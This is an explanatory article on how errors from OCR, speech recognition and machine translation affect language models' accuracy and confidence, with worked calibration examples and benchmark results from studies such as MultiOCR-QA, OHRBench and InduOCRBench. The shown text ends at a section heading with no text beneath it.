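# Language model confidence on OCR-degraded, speech-transcribed and machine-translated input

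## What are the three pipelines, and how is a model's confidence measured?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one short piece at a time. People use language models to answer questions, summarise documents and pull facts out of records. Often the input text comes from another program, called the upstream system, which produced it from a picture of a page, a sound recording or a passage in another language. When the language model works from that text alone, the two programs form a cascade.

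Optical character recognition (OCR) turns an image of a page into text, and newspaper archives depend on it. *A Machine Learning Approach to Quantitative Prosopography* (2018) used old newspapers to study groups of people. It took its text from Chronicling America, an online collection of scanned American newspapers, and found "a large amount of garbled text" there. *A Data-driven Investigation of Euphemistic Language* (2025) compared the use of "slave" and "servant" in nineteenth-century US newspapers. Human annotators had to decide which similar-looking strings in the archive were misreadings of the words being studied.

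Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns a recording into words. Dictation and many voice assistants begin with it. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven ASR systems on dictated emails, notes and prompts to AI assistants, where every error stays in the message unless the user spots it. Machine translation turns text in one language into text in another. When someone types a question in Swahili, the model that answers may have received only an English translation.

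### Error rates

Both standard error rates start from the smallest number of substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I) that separate the transcript from the correct text, and divide it by the length of the correct text (N):

error rate = (S + D + I) / N

This is called the character error rate (CER) when counted over characters and the word error rate (WER) when counted over words. For example, an OCR system might read a newspaper's "The clerk was fired on Monday" as "The derk was fined on Monday". The correct sentence has 29 characters, including spaces, and six words. Reading "cl" as "d" counts as one substitution and one deletion, and reading "r" as "n" is another substitution, so the CER is 3/29, or about 10%. Two of the six words are wrong, so the WER is 2/6, or about 33%.

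The two mistakes differ in a way that neither rate captures. "Derk" is a visible error because it isn't a word, so a reader can see that something went wrong and probably guess what. "Fined" is a hidden error because the sentence stays fluent but now reports a different event. "Derk" takes more edits to correct than "fined", even though only "fined" is harmful. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, makes the same complaint about bank statements and invoices, where reading 1,250.00 as 12,500.00 counts for no more than a few slips in a paragraph of prose.

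WER can exceed 100%, since extra words count as errors, and it depends on whether the scorer treats "seven" and "7" as the same word. It also gives little information about how the errors are spread. Mansoor and colleagues give the example of an eleven-sentence dictation with a WER of 9%. The recogniser may have got occasional words wrong throughout, or it may have dropped a full sentence and got the other ten right. Two of their systems, Zoom Scribe and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe, had nearly equal WER on English read in a quiet room (7.4% and 7.3%). On whispered English the figures were 34.7% and 8.8%, and almost all of the difference came from words that Zoom Scribe left out. Omissions can be the hardest errors to notice if the remaining words still form a sentence.

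### How these errors differ from typos

Typing mistakes are mostly small and leave the word recognisable. *Statistical Learning for OCR Text Correction* (2016) reports that roughly 80% of misspellings are a single edit from the intended word. OCR instead often confuses letters with similar shapes, reading "ri" as "n" or "m" as "iii". It also inserts or drops spaces. In the historical books that *Neural OCR Post-Hoc Correction of Historical Corpora* (2021) examined, words wrongly split in two made up 54% of the errors and misread words 43%. Some of the misread letters looked nothing like the correct ones. The mix of errors varies widely between collections, and *A Simple and Practical Approach to Improve Misspellings in OCR Text* (2021) cites a share of only 17% for all word-boundary errors.

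OCR research has long separated non-word errors, which a dictionary check can find, from real-word errors, which it cannot. A real-word error is hidden only if it also fits its sentence. *OCR Post-Processing Error Correction Algorithm using Google Online Spelling Suggestion* (2012) gives the example of "How is you day", where every word is in the dictionary but the error is still detectable because the sentence is ungrammatical.

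Newer OCR systems seem to produce fewer errors but more plausible ones. In *Error Patterns in Historical OCR*, Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues (2026) compared TrOCR, a dedicated OCR model, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input). They trained both on eighteenth-century pages and then ran them on about 10,000 lines of historical English print. Qwen had a CER of 0.60% and a WER of 2.5%, against 1.05% and 3.9% for TrOCR. A substantial fraction of both systems' errors were valid words, but where the print was unclear, Qwen more often substituted words that fit the sentence. For example, it read "rigorously enforced" as "merely enforced", which nearly reverses the meaning.

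Speech recognisers confuse words and phrases that sound alike. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025) gives an example in which "A millimeter roughly equals" was transcribed as "Miller made her roughly", which contains only real words. Mandarin and Japanese have many homophones, so a system can get the sound exactly right and still write the wrong character. *Phoneme-Guided Initialization for LLM-based Speech Recognition* (2026) measured the share of wrong characters that had the right sound. Its training method raised that share in all fifteen comparisons, so a smaller proportion of the remaining errors were fluent words unrelated to the sound.

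Machine translation errors tend to change the meaning of words. *Speech Meets ELF* (2026) examined one model that both transcribes and translates speech. Its transcription errors were mostly damaged word forms, but these almost never appeared in its translations, which instead changed the meaning. For example, the "recruitment" of troops became their "promotion". One experimental model is weak evidence about translation systems in general, but one would expect such errors from a system built to write fluent sentences.

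### Where a confidence figure comes from

Answer confidence is the language model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. It differs from upstream confidence, which is the score that an upstream system or a separate quality estimator gives to the characters, words or sentences of the transcript. The reliability of upstream confidence is a separate question. Researchers obtain answer confidence in three main ways.

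Token probability is the probability a language model assigns to each token, a word or part of a word, as it writes. If an answer consists of three tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, their product is 0.68. Products shrink as answers grow longer, so many researchers take the geometric mean instead, here 0.88. Both numbers measure the probability of a particular wording, not of the fact it states, so a model that divides its probability between "in 1912" and "1912" scores lower than it should. Lonkar similarly warns that high confidence in each token of an amount does not make it likely that the amount belongs in the debit column.

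A simpler method is to ask the model to include a confidence percentage with its answer. This works even when the company that runs the model does not release token probabilities. However, the percentage is generated text and need not match how often the model is right.

The third method is agreement among repeated samples. The researcher asks the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in the output, and if eight answers match, confidence is 80%. This takes ten times as much computation as asking once and needs a rule for deciding when differently worded answers are the same. In a cascade, all ten samples also start from the same transcript, so ten answers of "fined" would give a confidence of 100%.

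### Ten invented answers

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence should be correct. The table lists ten answers, invented for illustration, to questions about misread newspaper pages, sorted by confidence. For each row, the last two columns show what happens if a user accepts every answer down to that row and rejects the rest.

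| Answer | Confidence | Right? | Share of answers accepted | Error rate among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | yes | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 96% | yes | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 94% | no | 30% | 33% |
| 4 | 92% | yes | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 90% | yes | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 86% | no | 60% | 33% |
| 7 | 82% | yes | 70% | 29% |
| 8 | 70% | yes | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 52% | no | 90% | 33% |
| 10 | 40% | no | 100% | 40% |

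Six answers are right, so accuracy is 60%. Average confidence is 80%, so the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points. An average can hide the most harmful cases, which are better counted directly. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, label a speech recogniser's token overconfident if it is wrong and its confidence is at least 0.7. By the same rule, answers 3 and 6 in the table are overconfident.

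Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers. With bins ten points wide, the top bin holds answers 1 to 5, with average confidence of 94% and accuracy of 80%, a gap of 14 points. Answers 6 and 7 share a bin with a gap of 34 points. Answers 8, 9 and 10 each have their own bin, with gaps of 30, 52 and 40 points. The average gap, weighted by bin size, is 26 points, which gives an ECE of 0.26. This is more than the 20 points of overconfidence because answer 8 was correct but had a confidence of only 70%, and the absolute value counts this underconfidence as error too. ECE alone therefore cannot show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident,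 as Huo and colleagues note. It also tends to be too high on small tests, where many bins hold only one or two answers.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and assigning confidence at random gives 0.5 on average. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 18 of them, so AUROC is 0.75. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it had given all ten answers 60% confidence, its ECE would be zero but its AUROC would be 0.5, and nobody could use its confidence to find the four mistakes.

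Selective prediction uses confidence to find the mistakes, and the system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases it answers. In the table, a threshold of 90% accepts five answers, four of them right, so accuracy rises from 60% to 80% at a coverage of 50%. A stricter threshold can lower accuracy. At 93%, only three answers pass and one is wrong, so accuracy falls to 67%. The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) summarizes all thresholds by averaging the error rate among accepted answers over every level of coverage. The table's AURC is 0.24, compared with 0.11 if all six right answers came first and an average of 0.40 for a random order.

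The right threshold depends on the cost of a mistake. Lonkar derives a rule for when to send an answer to a human reviewer. The answer should be reviewed if its probability of being right is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the chance that an error remains after review, c is the cost of the review and L is the loss from a wrong answer. If an error costs $100, a review costs $5 and 2% of reviewed answers are still wrong, the threshold is 93%. The rule only works if the probabilities are calibrated. To show with 95% confidence that a threshold keeps errors below one in a thousand cases, a tester needs about 2,995 independent cases without an error.

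Even on clean questions, leading models differ widely in how readily they guess when they don't know the answer. Artificial Analysis tests factual knowledge and reports, of the responses that are not correct, the share that are wrong answers rather than partial answers or refusals, so this rate measures guessing and not calibration. In autumn 2026 it was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon (*AA-Omniscience v1.1*) and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

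### Why lost accuracy is not lost calibration

Many studies of damaged text report only accuracy. Suppose a model gets 90% of questions right on clean text, with average confidence of 90%, and 60% right on OCR text. If its average confidence on the OCR text also falls to 60%, the model is less useful, but its confidence still indicates how often it is right. If confidence falls only to 80%, as in the table, the model is overconfident by 20 points. Accuracy drops from 90% to 60% in both cases, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model is overconfident.

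WER and ECE do not always rise together. Huo and colleagues added noise to recordings of 400 English sentences and ran them through a medium-sized version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. WER began to climb quickly once the noise was louder than the speech. ECE stayed fairly steady until the noise was another 5 to 10 decibels louder, then got sharply worse. Over a wide range of noise levels, Whisper's confidence fell roughly in line with its accuracy. But Whisper processed the noisy sound itself. A language model later in the cascade receives only the finished words, so its confidence may not fall.

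## Why can a wrong transcript leave the model confident?

A language model in a cascade estimates how likely its answer is to be right given the transcript, but the user needs to know how likely it is to be right given the original page or recording. These probabilities can differ whenever the transcript may contain errors that affect the answer. The model usually has no error rate for the upstream system, so unless something in the text looks wrong, it has little basis for reporting lower confidence.

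### Splitting the probability in two

The text is either right or wrong, so the chance of a right answer is a sum of two parts:

P(right) = P(text right) × P(right, given right text) + P(text wrong) × P(right, given wrong text)

Suppose the text is right 90% of the time. The model answers 95% of questions correctly from right text and 20% correctly from wrong text. Then:

P(right) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.855 + 0.02 = 0.875

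A model that is calibrated on clean text and notices nothing wrong will report about 0.95, so it is overconfident by 7.5 percentage points. Subtracting the formula from the reported confidence gives the gap in general:

gap = P(text wrong) × [P(right, given right text) − P(right, given wrong text)]

Here that is 0.1 × 0.75. Upstream errors therefore cause much overconfidence only if they are both common and harmful.

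The 7.5-point gap comes entirely from the questions with wrong text. Out of 1,000 questions, the model gets 45 wrong among the 900 with right text and 80 wrong among the 100 with wrong text, so a tenth of the questions account for nearly two-thirds of the mistakes. Lowering every confidence to 87.5% would make the average match the model's accuracy, but the user still couldn't tell which answers to check.

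The formula also depends on what counts as right text. If a single wrong character makes a text wrong, almost every text is wrong. At a CER of 1%, with independent errors, a page of 1,000 characters has a chance of about 1 in 23,000 of being perfect. Most of those errors would be harmless, so P(right, given wrong text) would be high. Counting only errors in the words that the answer depends on is more useful. Wrong text is then rarer but more harmful, and P(right) is the same under both definitions.

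### How redundancy helps

P(right, given wrong text) depends on whether the rest of the text contains clues to the answer. If OCR misreads the date of a fire, the article may repeat the date or say that the fire happened "last Tuesday". If such clues raise P(right, given wrong text) from 0.2 to 0.8, P(right) rises from 0.875 to 0.935 and the gap shrinks to 1.5 points. There are no such clues for an account number that appears only once.

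Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, put typing errors into 384 multiple-choice questions and gave them to eleven models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters. Replacing words with homophones that had a different meaning lowered average accuracy only from 60.9% to 60.5%. In one question about Nintendo consoles, "currently" became "original sin", and the answer was still correct. Mibayashi and Ohshima suggest that the surrounding words often held enough information. They also gave the models undamaged answer options, which a question about a badly scanned page might not include.

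### Visible errors, hidden errors and lost information

*Reading Between the Lines* (Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model misreading a "50 mph" speed sign as "60 mph". The paper studies vision-language models, which receive the image of the sign. In a cascade, the language model receives only the transcript, and it can go wrong in three ways.

The transcript might read "5O rnph", with a letter O in place of the zero. This error is visible, so the model may lower its confidence or work out that the sign says 50, although it may do neither.

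If the transcript wrongly reads "60 mph", the error is hidden because 60 mph is an ordinary speed limit. Based on the text alone, "60" is the correct answer, so high confidence in it is reasonable. Names, dates and amounts are especially prone to hidden errors because many alternatives fit the sentence equally well. Nguyen and Zang (2026), in *Equal CER, Unequal Damage*, give the example of an agency's acronym, AGFD, misread as ACFD. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) found that a single wrong syllable in Korean can change what a question asks.

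Finally, the sign might have a smaller plate underneath that says "Trucks 40", which the OCR system skips. The transcript "50 mph" is accurate but incomplete, and a truck driver who relies on it gets the wrong answer. Some lost information leaves a trace, such as a sentence that stops halfway, but this loss doesn't. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño et al., 2026) reports that, in tests on 175 pages from the archives of the Uruguayan dictatorship, some OCR models left out large passages at the beginning, middle or end of a page.

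### Why no later step can restore lost information

An OCR system might transcribe two road signs, one marked 50 mph and the other 60 mph, as "60 mph". The language model then receives the same input for both, so apart from random variation it must give the same answer with the same confidence. A better prompt or a larger model doesn't change this. If 95 out of every 100 signs with that transcript are marked 60 mph, the best possible confidence in 60 mph is 95% for all of them, and no method that uses only the text can pick out the other five.

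Information theory states the same limit more generally. Let Y be the right answer, A the recording and T the transcript. The mutual information I(Y; T) measures how much T reduces uncertainty about Y. Since the upstream system makes T from A, the information in the recording splits into two parts:

I(Y; A) = I(Y; T) + I(Y; A | T)

The last term is the additional information the recording gives about the answer once the transcript is known. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) calls it the "acoustic surplus". A language model that receives only T can't recover any of this surplus, because nothing computed from T alone can contain more information about Y than T does. According to the paper, the surplus should be close to zero for tasks such as factual questions and topic classification, where the words are usually enough, but this doesn't hold if the transcript contains serious errors.

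A model can correct some errors in a transcript using general knowledge from its training data. For example, if it has learned the date of a famous battle, it can correct a misread year. But that knowledge doesn't help it correct a misread amount on a private invoice.

A cascade can also discard the upstream system's uncertainty. If the OCR system gave "60" a probability of 55% and "50" a probability of 45%, plain text keeps only "60". A cascade that kept both candidates could weight the answer from each by its probability. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, also warn that when a confidence score passes from one component to another, the next user may take it to be about something else. The model's 95% is its confidence in the answer given the OCR text, but the user is likely to read it as confidence in the answer given the original page.

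### How fluent upstream systems hide their errors

An upstream system can use two kinds of evidence: how well a candidate text matches the image or sound, and how plausible that text is as language. Bayes' rule combines them:

P(text | image) ∝ P(image | text) × P(text)

Take the newspaper sentence "The clerk was fired on Monday", with the word "fired" badly printed. The numbers below are invented.

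| Candidate | Match to the image | Plausibility as language | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| fircd | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| fired | 0.3 | 0.002 | 0.0006 |
| fined | 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.0008 |

A system that goes by shape alone writes "fircd", which a reader would notice and could probably correct. If the system also weighs plausibility, it writes "fined", and nobody would notice the error. The same system would correctly write "fired" in an article about layoffs, where that word is more plausible. A strong built-in language model therefore removes many errors but makes some of the remaining ones harder to see. Vision-language models learn to use both shape and plausibility in training, though they don't calculate them separately.

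*Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) shows both effects in a test of the OCR model DeepSeek-OCR on scrambled words. The model correctly restored "ayreadl" to "already", but it read "eepetadr", a scrambled "repeated", as "expected". *Bridging ASR and LLMs for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2025) gives a similar example from people whose speech is hard to understand. Someone said "The hotel owner shrugged". HuBERT-CTC, a recogniser with no separate language model, wrote "otl omner shrugg". Whisper wrote "the hotel man", which reads well but leaves out "shrugged". Whisper still had the lower average character error rate (CER), 18% against 28%. Adding the language model Vicuna to Whisper cut the rate to 9% and got this sentence right.

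Nguyen and Zang provide the best counts of how often a letter error turns one real word into another. They compared two classical OCR systems with four general vision-language models. As a baseline, they made the same number of random letter changes to each misread word. The table shows their results for printed text.

| Language | Vision-language models | Random changes to the same words | Classical OCR | Random changes to the same words |
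|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 30% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| French | 30% | 4% | 7% | 9% |
| Spanish | 29% | 2% | 11% | 10% |
| Vietnamese | 87% | 18% | 25% | 20% |
| Urdu | 55% | 12% | 46% | 47% |
| English | 14% | 5% | 18% | 22% |

The vision-language models produced real words far more often than random changes did in all six languages, while the classical systems stayed close to the random rate. In English, however, the classical systems had the higher share. These figures only approximate the share of hidden errors, because a real word may not fit its sentence and a wrong name may not be in the word list. Estimates also vary between studies, so comparisons within one study are more reliable than any single percentage. *Confidence-Aware Document OCR Error Detection* (2024), for example, cites 59% for real-word errors in OCR generally.

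Gardella and colleagues found more serious substitutions on their Uruguayan pages. Vision-language models replaced names of people and countries with other plausible names, mostly where the print was clearly legible. Where a region had no readable text, most of the models in the comparison wrote plausible words, even though they had been instructed to mark unreadable text as illegible. Different models wrote different words, which suggests the words came from language patterns learned in training.

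Translation may hide its errors even more thoroughly, since only 0.58% of the translations in *Speech Meets ELF* contained a damaged word form.

Fluent systems may still be the better choice, because they make fewer errors overall. Median CER on the Uruguayan pages was 2.0% for Qwen 3.6, a vision-language model, and 11.9% for Tesseract, a classical OCR system. But the number of hidden errors can rise while the total falls. For example, one system might misread the key words for 100 questions, with 10 of those errors hidden, while another misreads them for 30, with 15 hidden. The second would give more right answers but leave more errors that the model can't detect.

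### A testable prediction

If this argument is right, visible errors should lower both accuracy and confidence, while hidden errors should lower accuracy but leave confidence high. A researcher could test this by making two damaged versions of the same passages, one with non-words and one with real words that fit their sentences. The researcher would adjust the damage until accuracy drops equally in both, say from 90% to 75%, because more harmful errors would normally lower confidence more anyway. Average confidence should then be near 75% for the passages with non-words and near 90% for those with real words.

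No published study appears to have made this comparison. Mibayashi and Ohshima come closest, but they measured only accuracy. Typos that garbled words lowered accuracy by 4.7 points when two keystrokes were swapped and by 6.7 points when one key was wrong, while homophones lowered it by 0.4 points. The homophones came from a preset list, so fewer words may have changed. Some, such as "original sin", clearly didn't fit the sentence, so those errors weren't hidden. Text from real scans contains both kinds of error, so it can't be used to compare them unless someone labels each error.

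*Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026), an analogous study of image classifiers, did match the loss of accuracy. It compared visibly degraded images with clear images of subtypes missing from the training data. For the same loss of accuracy, confidence fell by 17.3 points on the degraded images and 9.9 points on the unfamiliar subtypes. The smaller drop on the clear images fits the direction of the prediction, but confidence did fall in both cases.

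Some studies have measured confidence on text with typos, which are mostly visible errors. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested small models that choose between given options and return a probability for each. Typos in 20% of characters lowered one 0.8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 10 points on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Its ECE rose by 0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.09. If its confidence had stayed the same, ECE would probably have risen by about 0.10, unless the model had been underconfident before. Its confidence therefore seems to have fallen enough to match much of the drop in accuracy.

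Other results are less encouraging. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, set confidence thresholds for similar models on clean text so that accepted answers would reach a promised accuracy. Ordinary typing noise was enough to push accuracy below that level. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) tested LLaDA, a language model that fills in masked words over several passes, on maths word problems. AUROC was 0.67 on clean text, 0.63 with real human misspellings and 0.58 with swapped characters. The misspellings left all the numbers intact, and accuracy was 77%, compared with 37% with swaps. Swaps can also create hidden errors, such as turning 51 into 15, so visible errors alone may not explain the larger drop in AUROC.

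The closest evidence on hidden errors comes from studies that gave models false but fluent passages. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) added misleading context to questions that models mostly answered correctly without it. The models switched to wrong answers, often with high certainty, and Qwen2.5-7B became more confident than it had been without the context. *NOVA* (2026) added false passages alongside correct ones. Average confidence stayed about the same, while ECE rose and AUROC fell, so even a visible conflict between passages did not reliably lower confidence. A whole false passage pushes a model towards a wrong answer much more strongly than one misread word does, so the size of the effect may not carry over to transcripts.

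Losing information is roughly like a test in which none of the passages given to a model contains the answer. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that calibration got worse in such tests, but confidence became more spread out, so the models seem to have reacted to some of the gaps. They would have less to react to in the truck driver's case, because the transcript still contains a speed limit.

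## How often does OCR text produce wrong answers, and does confidence warn of them?

In tests on historical English and French texts, language models were 4 to 12 percentage points less accurate on raw OCR output than on corrected text. The losses were much larger for some kinds of business document, and OCR accuracy was a poor predictor of which ones. None of these tests measured answer confidence, so we can only infer whether it would have warned of the mistakes.

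### Historical texts in three languages

Some libraries are starting to replace keyword search with language models that answer readers' questions, according to *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026). In *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs in Question Answering on Multilingual Noisy OCR Data* (2025), Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues built the MultiOCR-QA dataset to test how OCR errors affect such answers. It has about 50,000 questions on English, French and German texts, most of them German. Each text comes as raw OCR output and in a corrected version, and a model answers the same question from each.

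The language model Llama 3.1 70B picked names, dates, numbers and phrases out of the corrected text, then wrote a question for each. Every question in the dataset should therefore have an answer in the corrected text, so the dataset doesn't test whether a model declines questions that have no answer there.

The results below come from an earlier version of the study, which also included American newspapers, so the English figures in particular may differ from the final ones. GPT-3.5 corrected the newspaper text, but the corrected version may still contain errors. The table gives the percentage of responses that contained the expected answer, first from corrected text and then from raw OCR.

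| Model | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.4 → 48.7 | 54.8 → 43.0 | 15.9 → 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.3 → 52.0 | 51.4 → 41.3 | 15.4 → 5.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 53.2 → 49.2 | 52.6 → 42.1 | 11.6 → 4.5 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 57.9 → 51.4 | 48.3 → 39.0 | 11.2 → 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.4 → 48.8 | 54.0 → 43.2 | 17.7 → 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 60.0 → 54.3 | 57.6 → 46.1 | 16.4 → 6.5 |

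The models lost 4 to 9 points in English and 9 to 12 in French. Size made little difference in French, where the two Qwen models lost almost the same amount. In German the models lost around 60% of the few answers they had got right, but these figures are hard to interpret because the corrected German text still contained many errors and the reference answers were often wrong. Native speakers who checked 100 question–answer pairs rated the German answers' correctness at only 1.6 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.8 for English and 3.3 for French.

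The scoring also counts some harmless errors as mistakes. When a model was asked who had read out a report, it answered "Bürgermeistet Mousson", copying a misreading of "Bürgermeister" (mayor). A reader would still know who was meant. BERTScore, which compares answers by meaning instead of exact wording, fell by only 1% to 5% in English and French. But BERTScore probably understates the damage, since a wrong answer on the right topic can still score well.

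Another answer was nonsense. When asked what a man had said about his leg, Gemma 2 27B answered from the corrected text that his sense of it was gone, but from the raw text that "the fence of his leg is gone". Old books often print "s" in a long form that looks like "f". "Fence" is a real word, but the model repeated it even though it clearly makes no sense here.

### Error levels, error types and attempts at correction

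Piryani and colleagues also sorted the paragraphs into three equal groups by character error rate (CER). The French groups were below 3.6%, between 3.6% and 5.6%, and above 5.6%. The published German boundaries, 85% and 89%, match the German word error rates, whose median was 87%. They can't be CERs, because the median German CER was 26%.

They tested the effects of different error types only on Gemma 2 27B and described the results mostly in words. Inserted characters did little harm until there were many of them. Substitutions did the most harm in English and French, with deletions close behind at the highest error level. The paper contradicts itself on German. One passage describes substitutions as less disruptive than in the other languages, but the summary lists them among the most damaging errors. A paragraph with many substitutions probably has many other errors too, so this comparison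 can't isolate the effect of each type.

Correcting the OCR text with a language model lowered the share of expected answers. On 513 English questions, Gemma 2 27B gave the expected answer 58.1% of the time from the reference text, 46.2% from raw OCR, and 43.1% when it corrected the OCR text first. However, that correction raised the share of answers that matched the expected wording exactly from 9.4% to 12.3%. Correcting the answer afterwards gave the expected answer 41.3% of the time. The final version of the study concludes that such corrections have limited benefits and can make results worse. Correction might also replace visible errors with fluent ones that are harder to notice, but this test did not check for that.

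### Why OCR accuracy predicts answer accuracy poorly

French text in MultiOCR-QA had an average CER of 5%, compared with 10% for English, but the models lost more accuracy in French. The texts and questions differ between the languages, so this is only weak evidence that CER is a poor predictor of accuracy loss.

Stronger evidence comes from Sun, wangdexian and colleagues (2026), in *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*. Their test, InduOCRBench, has 570 documents of eleven difficult kinds, totalling 3,402 pages. They ran ten OCR systems on the documents, including conventional tools, specialised OCR models and general vision-language models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. A search program then picked passages from the OCR text, GPT-5 answered questions from those passages, and another language model graded the answers. Average results for nine of the eleven kinds follow.

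| Kind of document | OCR accuracy | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual fonts | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| Styling that carries meaning | 82.9% | 52.8% |
| Watermarks | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Very high resolution | 78.8% | 85.2% |
| Complex backgrounds | 77.4% | 88.7% |
| Old Chinese books | 42.8% | 50.2% |
| Tables that run across pages | 40.7% | 63.8% |
| Very wide pages | 28.1% | 49.1% |
| Very long pages | 23.6% | 42.6% |

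Across the table, better OCR tends to go with better answers. But watermarked pages and pages with meaningful styling differ by 37 points in answer accuracy, despite having almost the same OCR accuracy. A watermark damages scattered characters, which can usually be inferred from the surrounding text. Styling such as underlining, colour or strikethrough is often lost entirely, even when every letter is right.

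One example is a contract that set a delivery deadline of 60 days and a penalty of $2,000 a day, with the earlier terms of 90 days and $5,000 struck through. The OCR system read every character correctly but dropped the strikethrough, leaving "ninety (90) sixty (60) days" and "$5,000 $2,000 per day". The language model detected the conflict but could not determine which terms applied, and it attributed the conflict to drafting errors in the contract. A user who trusted that explanation would have looked for the fault in the contract rather than in the OCR output. If someone had struck out a whole clause without replacing it, there would have been no conflict to detect, because the transcript would have shown an ordinary clause that still seemed to apply.

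The 37-point difference partly reflects how Sun and colleagues chose the questions. GPT-5 wrote the questions for most kinds of document, but people wrote those for the styled pages and deliberately asked about things like underlined words and red notes. The result therefore shows how much accuracy falls when an answer depends on styling, but not how often answers depend on styling in ordinary use. The percentages may also be relative to the results with perfect text, since the paper gives the answer accuracy for perfect text as 100% on every kind of document in one comparison and 89.8% on average in another.

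Forms and receipts have a similar problem with layout. A form may print "Date" in one column and the date in another, and plain text can lose the connection between them. Anvari (2026), in *From Pixels to Pairs*, had five small open models extract such pairs from forms and receipts, using both clean text and the output of three OCR engines. In 10 of 27 comparisons, the model that did best on clean text was not the best on OCR text. A company that chooses a model by testing it on clean text may therefore not get the best one for OCR text. These tests also measured only accuracy, not confidence.

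### Failures to find the passage and failures to answer from it

MultiOCR-QA gives the model the right paragraph. In a large archive, a search program called a retriever has to find that paragraph first, and OCR errors can cause the retriever to miss it. For example, a keyword search for "clerk" won't find a page where the OCR system read the word as "derk". The combination of a retriever and a language model is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

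Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OCR Hinders RAG*, tested retrieval and answering separately, then together. Their test, OHRBench, has 8,498 questions on 8,561 pages from textbooks, laws, newspapers, financial reports and other documents. GPT-4o wrote the questions from human-corrected text. For retrieval, they measured how much of the evidence appeared in the two top-ranked passages. For answering, they gave the model the right page and compared the words in its answer with those in the expected answer. All scores in the table are out of 100 except edit distance, which is similar to CER.

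| Source of the text | Edit distance | Retrieval | Answering from the right page | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-corrected | – | 70.0 | 43.9 | 36.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.18 | 59.2 | 37.5 | 31.1 |
| MinerU | 0.24 | 50.1 | 36.7 | 30.0 |
| GOT | 0.27 | 45.4 | 27.8 | 24.6 |
| Marker | 0.28 | 56.6 | 35.9 | 29.5 |

Even with the best OCR system, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the score over both steps fell by 5 points from 36, or 14%. It also fell by about 15% in each step measured separately. The answering models were small (Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B) and scored only 36 with corrected text, so many of their errors were not caused by OCR.

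GOT and Marker had nearly the same edit distance, but Marker scored higher in every column. In the answering step, the gap was widest on questions that required joining paragraphs in the right order, where Marker scored 26 and GOT scored 7. Over both steps, MinerU's text did almost as well as corrected text on plain-text questions (41 against 45), but much worse on chart questions (9 against 33), because MinerU can't read charts.

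When Zhang and colleagues made recognition errors severe enough to affect more than 60% of the questions, most retrievers and language models lost nearly half their performance. A retriever that compares meanings was no more robust than one that matches keywords. They also tested formatting changes that leave the content intact, such as bold text or a different way of writing tables. With damaged evidence, Qwen2-72B answered more questions correctly than the smaller Qwen2-7B, by 9.4 percentage points with formatting changes but only 3.5 with recognition errors. This fits the limit on lost information, because a better model can work through an awkward layout but can't recover a number that is no longer there.

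In InduOCRBench, whether retrieval or answering failed depended on the kind of document. Sun and colleagues compared perfect text with the output of PaddleOCR-VL, the best on average of the ten systems they tested. With the OCR output, the retriever found about 22 points less of the evidence on very long and very wide pages, and answer accuracy fell by about as much. On styled pages, the retriever found 11 points less, but accuracy fell by 41 points. In most of those cases, the model apparently received the right passage and still answered incorrectly.

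These two kinds of failure may affect confidence differently. If the retriever misses the passage, the model gets text that doesn't answer the question, and the tests in the previous section suggest that models sometimes react to this. If the model gets the right passage but OCR has changed or removed the crucial detail, the passage still appears to answer the question. Confident mistakes should therefore be more common on styled pages than on very long ones. But a question about "the underlined sentence" might reveal the loss, since the transcript would show no underlining, and Sun and colleagues don't report how often GPT-5 declined to answer.

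### What researchers have measured about confidence

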